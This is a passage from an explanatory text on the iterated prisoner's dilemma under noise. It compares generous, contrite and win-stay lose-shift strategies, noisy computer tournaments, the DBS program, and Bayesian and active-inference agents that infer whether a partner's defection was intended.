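| Ben | C | C | D | D | C |

After the execution error, their moves differ, so both defect in round 3. Their moves now match, so both cooperate in round 4, two rounds after the error. After the perception error, Ben defects alone in round 3 because of his misreading, and the same recovery follows. Cooperation returns one round later in this case because the first real defection, which both players can see, comes in round 3 instead of round 2.

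At ε = 0.05, the players' moves differ in 9.5% of rounds. Each player cooperates only 5% of the time after those rounds, by accident, and 95% of the time after all other rounds. Overall they cooperate about 86% of the time, slightly less often than two GTFT players with q = 1/3, because each accident usually leads to three defections, including the accidental one.

*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* compares all 16 rules that look back one round and do not randomise. When errors are very rare, only three of them achieve full cooperation between two players using the same rule. One always cooperates and another cooperates except after mutual defection, but neither is ever an equilibrium. The third, WSLS, is an equilibrium if b is at least 2c.

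Below that ratio, a constant defector can exploit WSLS. Suppose Ana uses WSLS and Ben always defects. When she cooperates, the moves differ, so she defects in the next round. The moves then match, so she cooperates again. Ben therefore exploits her every second round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she averages 0.5 points a round and Ben averages 3, the same as he would earn from mutual cooperation. In the benefit-cost form, Ben averages b/2 by defecting and b − c by cooperating, hence the condition that b be at least 2c.

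Noise and random endings make WSLS harder to sustain. An intended defection saves a player c and puts the next round's cooperation at risk, but that round may never come, and errors blur the difference between cooperating and being punished. The benefit-cost ratio then has to be at least

1 + 1/(δ(1 − 2ε)²).

With a continuation probability of δ = 7/8 and an error rate of ε = 1/8, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only if the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation is at least about 3.03. Of the four ratios in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, only 4 is high enough.

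WSLS players can also exploit their partners. If Ana defects by accident against someone who always cooperates, she earns T and the moves differ, so she keeps defecting until another error occurs. Jervis's spiral and deterrence models both apply here, because her first defection was an accident and her later ones exploit a partner who never punishes.

Boerlijst and colleagues proposed a more cautious version of WSLS called Prudent Pavlov, in which players return to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It still recovers from both kinds of error, and a constant defector exploits it every third round instead of every second one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this makes it stable when errors are rare and the continuation probability is above about 0.62, whereas ordinary WSLS is not stable at any continuation probability.

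### Tit-for-two-tats

When two players both use tit-for-two-tats (TF2T), a single error of either kind provokes no retaliation. The other three rules either restore cooperation after retaliation has begun or leave it to chance whether retaliation begins.

If the computer changes two of Ana's moves in a row, Ben defects once in reply. Ana sees only one defection and keeps cooperating. Three defections in a row would provoke two, and those two would provoke one. Each run of retaliation is one defection shorter than the last, so the retaliation ends unless new errors extend it. If both players defect two rounds in a row, they can get stuck defecting, but a single accidental cooperation is enough to free them. At ε = 0.05, two TF2T players cooperate about 95% of the time, almost as often as two players who never retaliate.

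This patience leaves TF2T open to partners who defect in every other round. Suppose Ben uses TF2T and there are no errors:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's move | D | C | D | C | D | C |
| Ben's move | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Ana's payoff | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben's payoff | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Ana averages 4 points a round and Ben 1.5. If she always defected instead of sometimes cooperating, she would exploit him only in the first two rounds and then earn 1 point a round.

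David Gladstein's program TESTER, submitted to Axelrod's second tournament, looked for partners of this kind. According to the Axelrod library's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, TESTER opened with a defection. If its partner ever defected, it cooperated as an apology and then played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it alternated between cooperating and defecting.

Noise gives TF2T some protection, because an accidental defection between two deliberate ones can set off a punishment. With b = 8, c = 2 and an error rate of 1/8, Ana averages about 5.3 points a round in a long game if she alternates between choosing to cooperate and choosing to defect, compared with 5.2 if she always chooses to cooperate. She can raise her average to about 5.6 by watching which of her moves take effect and choosing to cooperate only after a defection, whether deliberate or accidental. Ben may see her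 cooperation after each defection as an apology.

He could remove Ana's temptation to alternate by occasionally retaliating against a single defection. If he defects with probability c/(2b) whenever exactly one of her last two moves was a defection, she no longer gains by alternating in a long game with rare errors. At a benefit-cost ratio of 4, that is one time in eight. He would still retaliate after two defections in a row and would be only slightly less lenient. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* studies rules that respond to several of a partner's past moves. It reports that almost all the rules that can sustain full cooperation in the absence of errors remain close to equilibrium when execution errors are very rare.

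### How the rules compare

These recoveries, apart from the cases with a tit-for-tat partner, assume that both players use the same rule. Two good rules can work badly together. Suppose Ana uses WSLS, Ben uses contrite tit-for-tat, and Ana defects by mistake. In the next round both defect, she because their moves differed and he because she is in bad standing. Their moves now match, so she cooperates, but he is still punishing her. His defection makes her defect in the next round, just as he returns to cooperation. They repeat this three-round cycle until another error breaks it. With very rare errors and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Boerlijst and colleagues' formula gives Ana an average of 2.33 points a round, whereas two players who both used WSLS, or both used contrite tit-for-tat, would each average close to 3. An experimenter who sees a long conflict between two such players therefore cannot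 conclude that either is unforgiving.

The table gives each rule's performance against itself. The cooperation rates are long-run averages with an execution error rate of 0.05.

| | GTFT, q = 1/3 | Contrite tit-for-tat | WSLS | TF2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a player tracks | Partner's last move | Both players' standing | Both players' last moves | Partner's last two moves |
| What follows one execution error | Two retaliations on average | One round of punishment | One round of mutual defection | No retaliation |
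| Cooperation rate | 87.5% | 91% | 86% | About 95% |
| Who can exploit it | Alternators and constant defectors, if q is too high | No one, if δb is greater than c | Constant defectors, if b/c is too low | Alternators |
| Which errors defeat it | Neither kind, but a low q slows recovery | Private perception errors | Neither kind | Neither kind singly; errors in quick succession can start an echo |

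## Computer tournaments and evolutionary simulations with noise

A rule that recovers well when both players use it may still do badly against other rules. Researchers usually compare rules in a round-robin tournament, a format that Axelrod popularized and describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Each rule plays every other rule, a copy of itself and a rule that moves at random. The rule with the highest average score wins, however many of its games it loses. Axelrod's first tournament had 14 entries and his second had 62. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and there were no errors.

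### The first noisy tournaments

Tit-for-tat still finished first when Axelrod reran his first tournament with occasional misperceptions, even though it fell into long echoes of retaliation. Many of the other entries were less forgiving and recovered even less often.

*When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) describes a tournament of 13 strategies designed around noise. Players chose how much to cooperate rather than one of two moves, and a random disturbance raised or lowered the amount before the partner saw it. Tit-for-tat did poorly. The winner, Nice and Forgiving, cooperated fully as long as the partner's apparent cooperation stayed fairly high. The effective strategies were generally generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

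Copying the other player's last move reduces cooperation in a game like this. Suppose full cooperation is 100 and Ana's 100 looks like 93 to Ben. If he copies what he sees, he gives 93, which may look like 90 or 97 to her. Neither player can give more than 100, so noise can push the level well below the maximum but never above it. A player who treats 93 as full cooperation stops the decline at the first step. The noise also affects every move, whereas Axelrod's programs misread only one move in a hundred.

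### Evolutionary simulations

In an evolutionary simulation, strategies that score well become more common in later generations. Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulations began with a random mix of strategies that reacted only to the partner's last move. Defectors did well at first by exploiting cooperative players. As these players disappeared, defectors declined and strategies close to tit-for-tat spread, but generous tit-for-tat eventually replaced them, as Grim (1996) recounts.

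Three strategies are enough to show why the order matters. The table gives each row player's long-run average points per round, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an execution error rate of 0.05, and q = 1/3 for GTFT.

| | Against TFT | Against GTFT | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2.25 | 2.86 | 1.10 |
| GTFT | 2.69 | 2.86 | 0.80 |
| Constant defector | 1.33 | 2.45 | 1.15 |

If 90% of the population always defects and the rest is split evenly between tit-for-tat (TFT) and generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), TFT players average 1.25 points, defectors 1.22 and GTFT players 1.00. TFT therefore spreads and displaces the defectors, while GTFT players lose too much to them to spread. Once the defectors have gone, GTFT replaces TFT because its players earn more in any mixture of the two. They do much better against TFT opponents and very slightly better against GTFT opponents (2.859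 points compared with 2.855).

The following year, Nowak and Sigmund allowed strategies to respond to both players' last moves and added new random variants as the simulation ran. Over long runs, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) usually took over. Like generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), it corrects mistakes, but it also exploits unconditional cooperators. These cooperators therefore earn much less than WSLS players in a WSLS population and cannot spread there. In a GTFT population, they earn almost as much as GTFT players when errors are rare, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

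WSLS players need other strategies to eliminate the defectors first, because a constant defector exploits them every second round. Even after that, with these payoffs, a lone defector earns the same 3 points per round as everyone else. Having WSLS players return to cooperation after mutual defection only 95% of the time fixes this by lowering the defector's average to about 2.95.

Wu and Axelrod (1995) judged WSLS less favourably. They tested it, along with generous and contrite tit-for-tat, in a noisy version of Axelrod's second tournament. They also ran an ecological simulation, in which existing rules become more or less common according to their scores but no new rules appear. *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* (Axelrod, 1993) describes a program that replays all 63 of the tournament's rules, including the random one, with adjustable noise.

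In Wu and Axelrod's study, generous tit-for-tat did very well against rules that had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat did even better once the surviving rules could cope with noise. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) was not robust. This last result probably differs from Nowak and Sigmund's because of the opponents. Nowak and Sigmund's WSLS players mostly faced simple strategies that had survived earlier rounds of selection, while Wu and Axelrod's faced programs that people had written to win a tournament, some designed to find and exploit weak partners.

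### The anniversary competitions

New competitions in 2004 and 2005 marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's tournaments. The 2004 event drew more than 220 entries. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) reports that a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another and collude to raise one member's score, and that three of them took the top three places.

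The 2005 competition had a separate noisy category, in which 165 programs played with an error rate of 10%. Two programs with teams of helpers finished first and second. DBS finished third, the best result for a program that did not rely on helpers. Au and Nau (2006) designed DBS, presented in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, to separate accidental defections from real changes in a partner's behaviour.

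A helper sacrifices its own score, so we can learn little from a team's success about how a single player should respond to an error. The success does show how much the entry rules matter, since DBS's two rivals would have had no helpers if each person had been allowed only one program.

### Programs trained to win

People wrote most of these programs by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained new ones against more than 170 opponents from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of strategies. Despite the title, they used an evolutionary algorithm for most of the training. For 500 generations, it kept the ten best of 40 candidates, then changed and recombined them to make the next 40. Some candidates were small neural networks, and others were finite-state machines, which switch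 between a fixed number of internal states according to the partner's last move.

The researchers then ran a tournament with 176 strategies, 200 rounds per game and a 5% error rate, and repeated it 50,000 times. They also ran an error-free version. The table gives average points per round, with ranks in brackets.

| Program | No errors | 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| DBS | 2.857 (12th) | 2.573 (1st) |
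| Neural network trained with noise | 2.864 (11th) | 2.534 (2nd) |
| Finite-state machine trained with noise | 2.919 (5th) | 2.515 (3rd) |
| Omega TFT, written to break echoes | 2.841 (15th) | 2.387 (8th) |
| Spiteful TFT | Outside the top 15 | 2.383 (9th) |
| Lookup table trained without noise | 2.955 (1st) | Outside the top 15 |

DBS finished first in at least three-quarters of the noisy repetitions. The lookup table, which had won when there was no noise, based its move on the partner's first two moves and both players' last two. Harper and colleagues suggest that this is too little information under noise, because the same few moves could be a probe, an apology or a retaliation. The neural networks also counted each player's cooperations and defections over the whole game, which made them somewhat less likely to be misled by one bad round.

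Spiteful TFT's ninth place is harder to reconcile with the idea that forgiving strategies do better under noise. This program plays tit-for-tat until its partner defects twice in a row, then defects forever. At a 5% error rate, even a partner who always means to cooperate will eventually defect twice in a row by accident. But when many of the other programs are harsh or exploitative, trying to restore cooperation often fails, so Spiteful TFT loses little by giving up.

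### What winning programs have in common

A single tournament, even when repeated, tests strategies against only one field of opponents. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) varied the field by drawing between 3 and 195 strategies at random for each trial. They ran about 45,600 tournaments, with and without noise and with fixed or random game lengths. The main results for noisy games of fixed length come from about 1,150 tournaments with error rates up to 0.1 and games of 1 to 200 rounds.

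DBS again had the best record, finishing first in at least half of the noisy tournaments it entered. Harper's two noise-trained programs came second and third. Two programs that could look up the length of the game and defect in the last two rounds came fourth and fifth. Harper and colleagues had excluded such programs from their own tournament.

Winners almost always continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation. When they cooperated and their partner defected, they typically cooperated again about half the time. Some winners of error-free tournaments never cooperated in that situation, but noisy tournaments had no such group of winners.

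Among all entrants, more forgiving programs, meaning those that cooperated more often after a partner's defection, tended to rank lower, even with noise. Glynatsi and colleagues also fitted a regression that holds other features of a program fixed. In it, going from never cooperating after a partner's defection to always doing so lowered a program by about 30% of the ranking without noise, but by only about 6% with it.

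Programs that cooperated more overall tended to rank higher in error-free tournaments but lower in noisy ones. One likely reason is that programs like Grim stop cooperating permanently after an accidental defection, so a generous partner keeps cooperating and gets no cooperation in return. In Bendor and colleagues' earlier tournament, by contrast, which had far fewer entrants, players did better by cooperating more than their partners.

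Winners also tended to cooperate about as often as the average program in their tournament. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore advise matching the average, but a program's cooperation rate depends partly on its partners. A tit-for-tat player, for example, cooperates more when its partners do. So the pattern may reflect how winners react to different opponents, and a program that simply aimed for the average rate might do badly.

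### Why the winners differ

No strategy is best against every opponent. Suppose there are no errors, the continuation probability is 7/8 and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a constant defector, Ana does best to defect from the first round. Against a Grim player, defecting in the first round would give her an expected total of at most 12 points, compared with 24 for cooperating throughout. She has to make her first move before she knows which type of partner she has, so the better choice depends on how common each type is.

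Adding one opponent can change the ranking of strategies. If the three strategies in the earlier table play a tournament in which each also plays a copy of itself, GTFT averages 2.12 points, TFT 2.07 and the constant defector 1.64. With a second constant defector, TFT ranks ahead of GTFT, 1.83 to 1.79.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, showed how much the other programs entered had helped tit-for-tat. They restored the surviving Fortran code and ran the tournament 25,000 times without noise. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Programs cooperated in 75% of moves. Many entrants had read about the first tournament and wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or worked well with it.

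When up to four programs from the Axelrod library were added, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments, depending on how many were added. In a field of 272 programs, however, it did not reach the top 16, and trained programs took most of the leading places.

With a 1% error rate in the original field, tit-for-tat also lost its lead. Games lasted 151 rounds on average, so about three moves went wrong in a typical game. Average cooperation fell to 65%. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time and tit-for-tat 70%. Borufsen's program, mostly tit-for-tat with extra rules for escaping echoes and mutual defection, came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, since many authors would have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

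Rankings also change with the error rate. DBS won at 5%, but Harper and colleagues found that it did not win at 1% with its default settings, which assume a certain amount of noise. Glynatsi and Knight's data show how far the choice of range can alter the results, even when the collection of strategies stays the same:

| Error rates included | Three best median ranks |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Grumpy; e; Tit-for-two-tats |
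| Below 0.5 | MEM2; Spiteful TFT; Nice Meta Winner |
| Up to 0.1 | DBS; the finite-state machine and the neural network trained with noise |

When the error rate is above 0.5, a player who chooses to cooperate will usually defect. Glynatsi and Knight found that the top strategies in the first row ranked high because of tournaments in this range and did poorly at lower error rates. Tit-for-two-tats's third place in that row is therefore not evidence that leniency helps when errors are occasional.

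The kind of error also matters, because contrition can repair execution errors but not misperceptions. Axelrod-Python's *Include noise* explains that the library changes a move after the program has chosen it, which is an execution error. Axelrod's rerun used misperceptions instead. A high rank in the library's noisy tournaments therefore does not show that a program could settle a dispute over who defected first.

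The winner depends on what counts as success. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out that tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a single error-free game, even though it won Axelrod's tournaments. In Harper and colleagues' noisy tournament, constant defectors outscored their partners in about 157 of 175 games but did not make the top 15 by average score. DBS outscored its partners in only about 103 games but finished first overall.

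As a strategy spreads under selection, it also has to do well against copies of itself. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* looks for strategies that cooperate with themselves and never let a partner earn more than they do in the long run. One of them, CAPRI, bases each move on the last three rounds and overwhelmed other strategies in evolutionary simulations under a wide range of settings. But the analysis weights distant rounds as much as early ones, so it offers less guidance for games as short as those in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, which lasted eight rounds on average. A CAPRI player may still be recovering from an accident when such a game ends.

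## Inferring whether a defection was intended

A player using generous tit-for-tat overlooks the same share of defections whether the partner has cooperated for fifty rounds or has just defected five times in a row. DBS, the program with the best record in noisy tournaments, instead uses the partner's past moves to judge whether a defection was an accident. A player who estimates intentions can forgive accidents without forgiving every defection. But the estimate may be wrong, and a partner who knows how the player forms it can exploit it.

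### From a defection to a probability

Suppose Ben meets a new partner, Ana, and assumes that she means either to cooperate in every round or to defect in every round. He believes that 90% of partners mean to cooperate, and the error rate is 1/8.

If he met 800 such partners, 720 would mean to cooperate, and 90 of those would defect by accident in the first round. The other 80 would be constant defectors, and 70 of them would actually defect. Constant defectors would therefore account for 70 of the 160 defections, or about 44%. In a second round, about 11 of the 90 cooperators would defect again, compared with about 61 of the 70 constant defectors. After two defections in a row, the chance that Ana is a constant defector is therefore about 84%.

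This applies Bayes' rule, which is easier to follow in odds. Each defection multiplies the odds that Ana is a constant defector by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 7 here, and each cooperation divides them by 7. The odds start at 1 to 9 and become 7 to 9 after one defection and 49 to 9 after two. If she cooperates after her first defection, they return to 1 to 9.

The table shows how the chance that Ana is a constant defector changes with Ben's starting belief and the error rate. Each cell gives that chance after one defection and after two in a row.

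| Ben's prior that Ana means to cooperate | ε = 1/8 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88%, 98% | 95%, 99.7% | 99%, 99.99% |
| 90% | 44%, 84% | 68%, 98% | 92%, 99.9% |
| 99% | 7%, 33% | 16%, 78% | 50%, 99% |

The rarer errors are, the less likely it is that a defection was accidental. After one defection, Ana is more likely to be a constant defector than a cooperator if Ben's prior probability of meeting a constant defector was greater than the error rate ε.

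Real partners are more varied than this. The player in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) estimates how often a partner cooperates after a cooperation and after a defection, and updates both estimates every round. Ana might also defect because she misunderstood the game. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) allows for mistaken goals and poor plans as well as actions that go wrong, whereas ε covers only actions that go wrong.

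### What a wrong guess costs

Even if Ben is 84% sure that Ana is a constant defector, it may be worth cooperating with her again. Suppose he has to choose between cooperating for at least one more round and defecting for the rest of the game. If Ana is actually cooperative, she would overlook his accidental defections, but she would never choose to cooperate again once he had started defecting for good.

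Suppose b = 8, c = 2, ε = 1/8 and δ = 7/8. If Ana is cooperative, Ben can expect another 42 points if he keeps cooperating but only 12 if he gives up, so he loses 30 points by giving up wrongly. If she is a constant defector, he loses only 1.5 points by cooperating for one more round. He should therefore give up only when the odds that she is a constant defector exceed 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. He would tolerate two defections in a row and stop cooperating after the third.

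With b = 3, Ben loses only 3.75 points by giving up wrongly, and the threshold falls to about 71%. He would then stop after the second defection, although his estimate of Ana's intentions is the same in both games. Many participants in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment also said they waited for two or three defections.

The result depends on how a cooperative partner would react. If Ana cooperated no matter what Ben did, he would earn more by defecting, even if he was sure she meant well.

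### Derived Belief Strategy

In *Accident or Intention*, Au and Nau (2006) introduce the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS) with a story from the First World War. British and German infantry were observing an informal truce when a salvo landed near them, and a German soldier shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the British believed him because the apology fitted the German infantry's earlier behaviour. DBS applies the same test to a defection, checking whether it fits the partner's earlier moves.

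Suppose Ben uses DBS. He sorts rounds into four situations, according to what he and Ana did in the round before, and predicts her move in each. At first he assumes she plays tit-for-tat. When she makes the same move several times in a row in one situation (three is enough in Au and Nau's illustration), he records it as a firm rule, such as "after mutual cooperation, Ana cooperates". Where he has no firm rule, he uses the frequency of her past moves, giving recent rounds more weight.

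If Ana breaks a firm rule, Ben keeps the rule and starts counting violations. If she follows it the next time the same situation arises, he resets the count and treats the defection as noise. If the count passes a threshold, he concludes that her behaviour has changed. He then keeps his old rules only provisionally while he learns new ones, and drops the old rules if they keep failing or a new rule contradicts them.

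Ben looks 60 rounds ahead, assumes that his current rules for Ana will hold throughout, and picks the move with the highest expected total. He cooperates even after a defection if his partner seems to play tit-for-tat.

The best version in the 2005 competition used a violation threshold of 4. A high threshold helps because errors can occur in a row. Au and Nau calculated that at an error rate of 10%, a 200-round game has an 84% chance of containing two errors in a row and a 16% chance of containing three. A player also loses fairly little by waiting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with a defector gets 1 point a round less than by defecting, whereas falling from mutual cooperation into mutual defection loses each player 2 points a round until they recover.

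Programs in this competition were not told when their own moves misfired, so they could not use contrition. If Ben's cooperation misfires and Ana retaliates, he sees only an unexplained defection. He tolerates it as he would an accident, which ends the cycle of retaliation even though Ana intended to defect. DBS tests whether a partner's pattern of behaviour has changed, not whether a particular move was intended.

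### How DBS earned its points

The best version of DBS averaged 408.0 points per game, compared with 388.4 for tit-for-two-tats and 388.2 for tit-for-tat, which came 30th and 33rd. The two programs ahead of it scored 433.8 and 414.1, but their teams, including the programs that helped them, averaged only 379.9 and 351.7. In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, Au (2006) recalculated the scores after removing each participant's entries one by one. According to Au and Nau, DBS would have won if teams had been limited to about ten programs.

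The next table shows the outcomes of games against the 105 programs outside such teams. The last column is calculated from the others using the competition's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the program defects | Both defect | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 2.46 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 2.34 |
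| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 2.26 |

DBS and tit-for-two-tats reached mutual cooperation about equally often, but DBS cooperated for fewer rounds with a partner who defected. It was about as lenient with accidental defections and gave up sooner on partners who kept defecting.

Au and Nau also entered a program that learned the partner's habits from frequencies, without separating noise from real changes. It finished around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two. They attribute this to the lack of noise detection, since a few errors close together can distort a weighted average. But the program also had its own rule for returning to cooperation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise detection. Au, Kraus and Nau later turned the noise detector into a component that can be added to any strategy, and tested it in noisy versions of two other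 games, Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes.

### Treating the intended move as hidden

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built a learning agent with an explicit probability that a move was an accident, which DBS lacks. They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which an agent has to infer the true state of the world from noisy observations. Here the hidden state is the pair of moves the players chose, and the observation is the pair that took effect.

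The model separates aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that an agent can reduce by learning. Nobody can predict whether the next move will misfire, however long the game lasts, but an agent can learn how its partner chooses moves. The agent knows the error rate from the start, and it learns the partner's rule by counting how often each pair of intended moves seems to follow another.

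When the partner defects, the probability that the partner meant to cooperate is

εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)],

where p is the agent's prior probability that the partner would choose to cooperate in that round. This is the calculation Ben made after one defection, except that he assumed Ana's intention never changed. Here it can change every round.

The baseline agent learns and plans in the same way but treats the moves that took effect as the state. It cannot represent a partner who meant to cooperate but failed, so it counts each accident as evidence about how the partner chooses. It resembles learners that have no explicit model of intent, though it does model how one round leads to the next.

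Both agents choose moves by active inference, a method from theoretical neuroscience that gives weight to information as well as payoffs. An agent may therefore cooperate partly to find out whether its partner will reciprocate. When Mahadew and Shock removed the value of information, neither agent reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in more than 20% of rounds. With that value included, the intention model reached 70% at an error rate of 0.10.

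### Two agents that infer each other's intentions

Mahadew and Shock ran 30 games of 5,000 rounds at each error rate, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When two copies of the intention model played each other, each planning five rounds ahead, cooperation fell sharply as the error rate rose from 0.10 to 0.15.

| Error rate | Learned chance of cooperative intent after mutual cooperation | Chance that it lasts five rounds | Mutual cooperation achieved | If both always chose to cooperate |
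|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.15 | 0.761 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

The third column is the second raised to the fifth power, and it almost exactly matches the cooperation achieved. Mahadew and Shock suggest that agents cooperate as often as they expect cooperative intentions to last through their planning window. But they caution that many other relationships could fit three data points that all fall together. The match is also weaker evidence than it looks because the agents learned the second column's figures from the same games. The averages also hide a lot of variation, since at intermediate error rates cooperation lasted in some games and collapsed in others.

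Mistaking accidents for hostility more often was not why the agents collapsed. At all three error rates, an agent judging whether its partner had intended to cooperate in all five rounds or been hostile in all five could attribute up to two defections to noise. If the partner did intend to cooperate throughout, the agent would see two or fewer defections at least 97% of the time.

Mahadew and Shock attribute the collapse of cooperation to retaliation that each agent correctly reads as intended. Suppose the computer changes Ana's cooperation to defection. Ben decides that she probably meant to defect, so he defects on purpose. Ana correctly infers that he intended it and retaliates. Both now have more evidence that cooperation does not last, so they are less likely to forgive the next accident. In Jervis's terms, this is a spiral failure, although only Ben's first inference was mistaken.

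Slower learning increased cooperation. In the shorter runs that Mahadew and Shock used to choose settings, at an error rate of 0.10, agents cooperated 17% of the time when they updated their model of the partner every 5 rounds and 74% of the time when they updated it every 50 rounds. DBS is also slow to revise a rule after a few unexpected moves.

Starting beliefs made an even bigger difference at high noise. The main runs used a uniform prior, which treated every response by the partner as equally likely. With a prior that favoured reciprocity, mutual cooperation was 87%, 80% and 71% at the three error rates, close to the maximum possible. At an error rate of 0.15, mutual cooperation was only 14% with a prior that favoured defection. These results suggest that the collapse, which Mahadew and Shock call a property of mutual inference, also requires agents that start without expecting reciprocity.

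### When the intention model helps

The intention model did not collapse against tit-for-tat, which follows a fixed rule and so cannot lose trust in its partner. Mahadew and Shock report that the model had a consistent advantage over the baseline, though this advantage shrank to zero at an error rate of 0.25. The advantage was small in the shorter runs. With the settings chosen for each agent and an error rate of 0.10, mutual cooperation was 63% for the intention model and 57% for the baseline, and both averaged 2.57 points a round.

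Against win-stay, lose-shift, both agents learned to defect continually, which pays as well as mutual cooperation when errors are rare. The baseline did slightly better because the intention model took longer to start exploiting its partner. The intention model's advantage also largely disappeared in the Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, so misjudging a partner's intention matters less.

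The comparison with the baseline is flawed, as Mahadew and Shock acknowledge, because only the intention model had the true error rate. They argue that the baseline could not have used this information without representing intentions. But they also report that a baseline whose starting beliefs reflected the noise recovered much of the advantage, although it learned less accurately. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having information about how common accidents are.

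### Inferring the motive behind the move

Ben intended to retaliate during the collapse, but he did not mean to exploit Ana. She could have recognised this only by considering what he believed about her.

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that infers what its partner values. It adds the partner's payoff to its own, weighting the partner's payoff by the probability it assigns to the partner also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. In a game where one player decides whether to pay c to give the other b, it pays only if that probability is above c/b. It also tracks what the partner could have concluded from the moves both have seen, so if it has just defected, it can interpret a defection by the partner as a fair reply.

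The Bayesian Reciprocator forgives more as it becomes surer of its partner, for example after a long run of cooperation. In evolutionary simulations, the fixed cooperative strategies failed at error rates above 10%, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still did better than its rivals at rates of 20% to 30%. Perception errors were more damaging. When players judged one another by watching games they did not play in, selfish players took over at a perception error rate of 7.5%, because observers wrongly assumed that everyone had seen the same moves.

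The agents' very different starting knowledge may explain why this result seems to contradict the collapse that Mahadew and Shock found at lower error rates. The Bayesian Reciprocator began with a 50% belief that its partner was of its own type, and a list of every other type in the simulation. Mahadew and Shock's agents had to learn their partner's rule from scratch while the partner was learning too. Nobody has yet tested the two designs under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from inferring motives.

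### Exploitation disguised as error

A player who forgives probable accidents gives a partner a reason to make deliberate defections look accidental. Au and Nau call such a partner a "hypocrite", meaning a program that usually plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects without provocation. They concede that DBS cannot tell these defections from noise.

Suppose Ben uses DBS and has a firm rule that Ana cooperates after mutual cooperation. She could defect every third round. Each defection adds one violation to his count, but he resets the count to zero two rounds later, when she follows the rule again. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she averages 3.67 points a round and he averages 2 if there are no accidents and he keeps cooperating.

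Ben might do better by comparing Ana's overall defection rate with the error rate. At ε = 1/8, an honest cooperator defects in 12.5% of rounds. If Ana secretly chose to defect in a random 5% of rounds, she would defect in about 16% overall. Ben would need roughly 500 rounds to have an 80% chance of catching her with a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest partner. If she chose to defect in 20% of rounds, he would need about 40 rounds, still five times the length of an average game in the human experiments.

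The less often Ana cheats, the harder it is to detect, but the less she gains. With b = 8 and c = 2, Ana gains 1.5 points on average from each hidden defection, and Ben loses 6. If she chose to defect in 5% of rounds, she would gain about 0.6 points over eight rounds and he would lose 2.4. At 20%, she would gain 2.4 and he would lose 9.6.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that their agent would detect a false cooperator after just a few defections. This is plausible for someone who defects most of the time, but much less so for someone who defects about as often as noise causes accidental defections. They also gave the agent the possible types of cheat in advance.

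Generous tit-for-tat with a safe q deters hidden defections without identifying who defected on purpose, but it also punishes honest partners for their accidents. Ben could combine the two approaches by basing his chance of retaliating on his estimate of whether the defection was intended, while always keeping that chance above zero.

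## How people play when intentions are hidden

Ben could work out when to give up on Ana because he started with a figure for how common constant defectors were. The people in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment had to find this out by playing. The researchers recruited 384 volunteers at Harvard in 2009 and 2010, and each took part in only one of six treatments. Four treatments used the error rate of 1/8, each with a different benefit-cost ratio. The other two kept the ratio at 4 and lowered the error rate, to 1/16 in one and zero in the other.

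Like Ana and Ben, players learned when the computer had changed their own move but not when it had changed their partner's. The two moves had neutral labels, A and B. Players had time for about ten games in a 90-minute session, each with a new partner, and were matched so that their behaviour could not affect the people they would meet later. They earned $22 on average.

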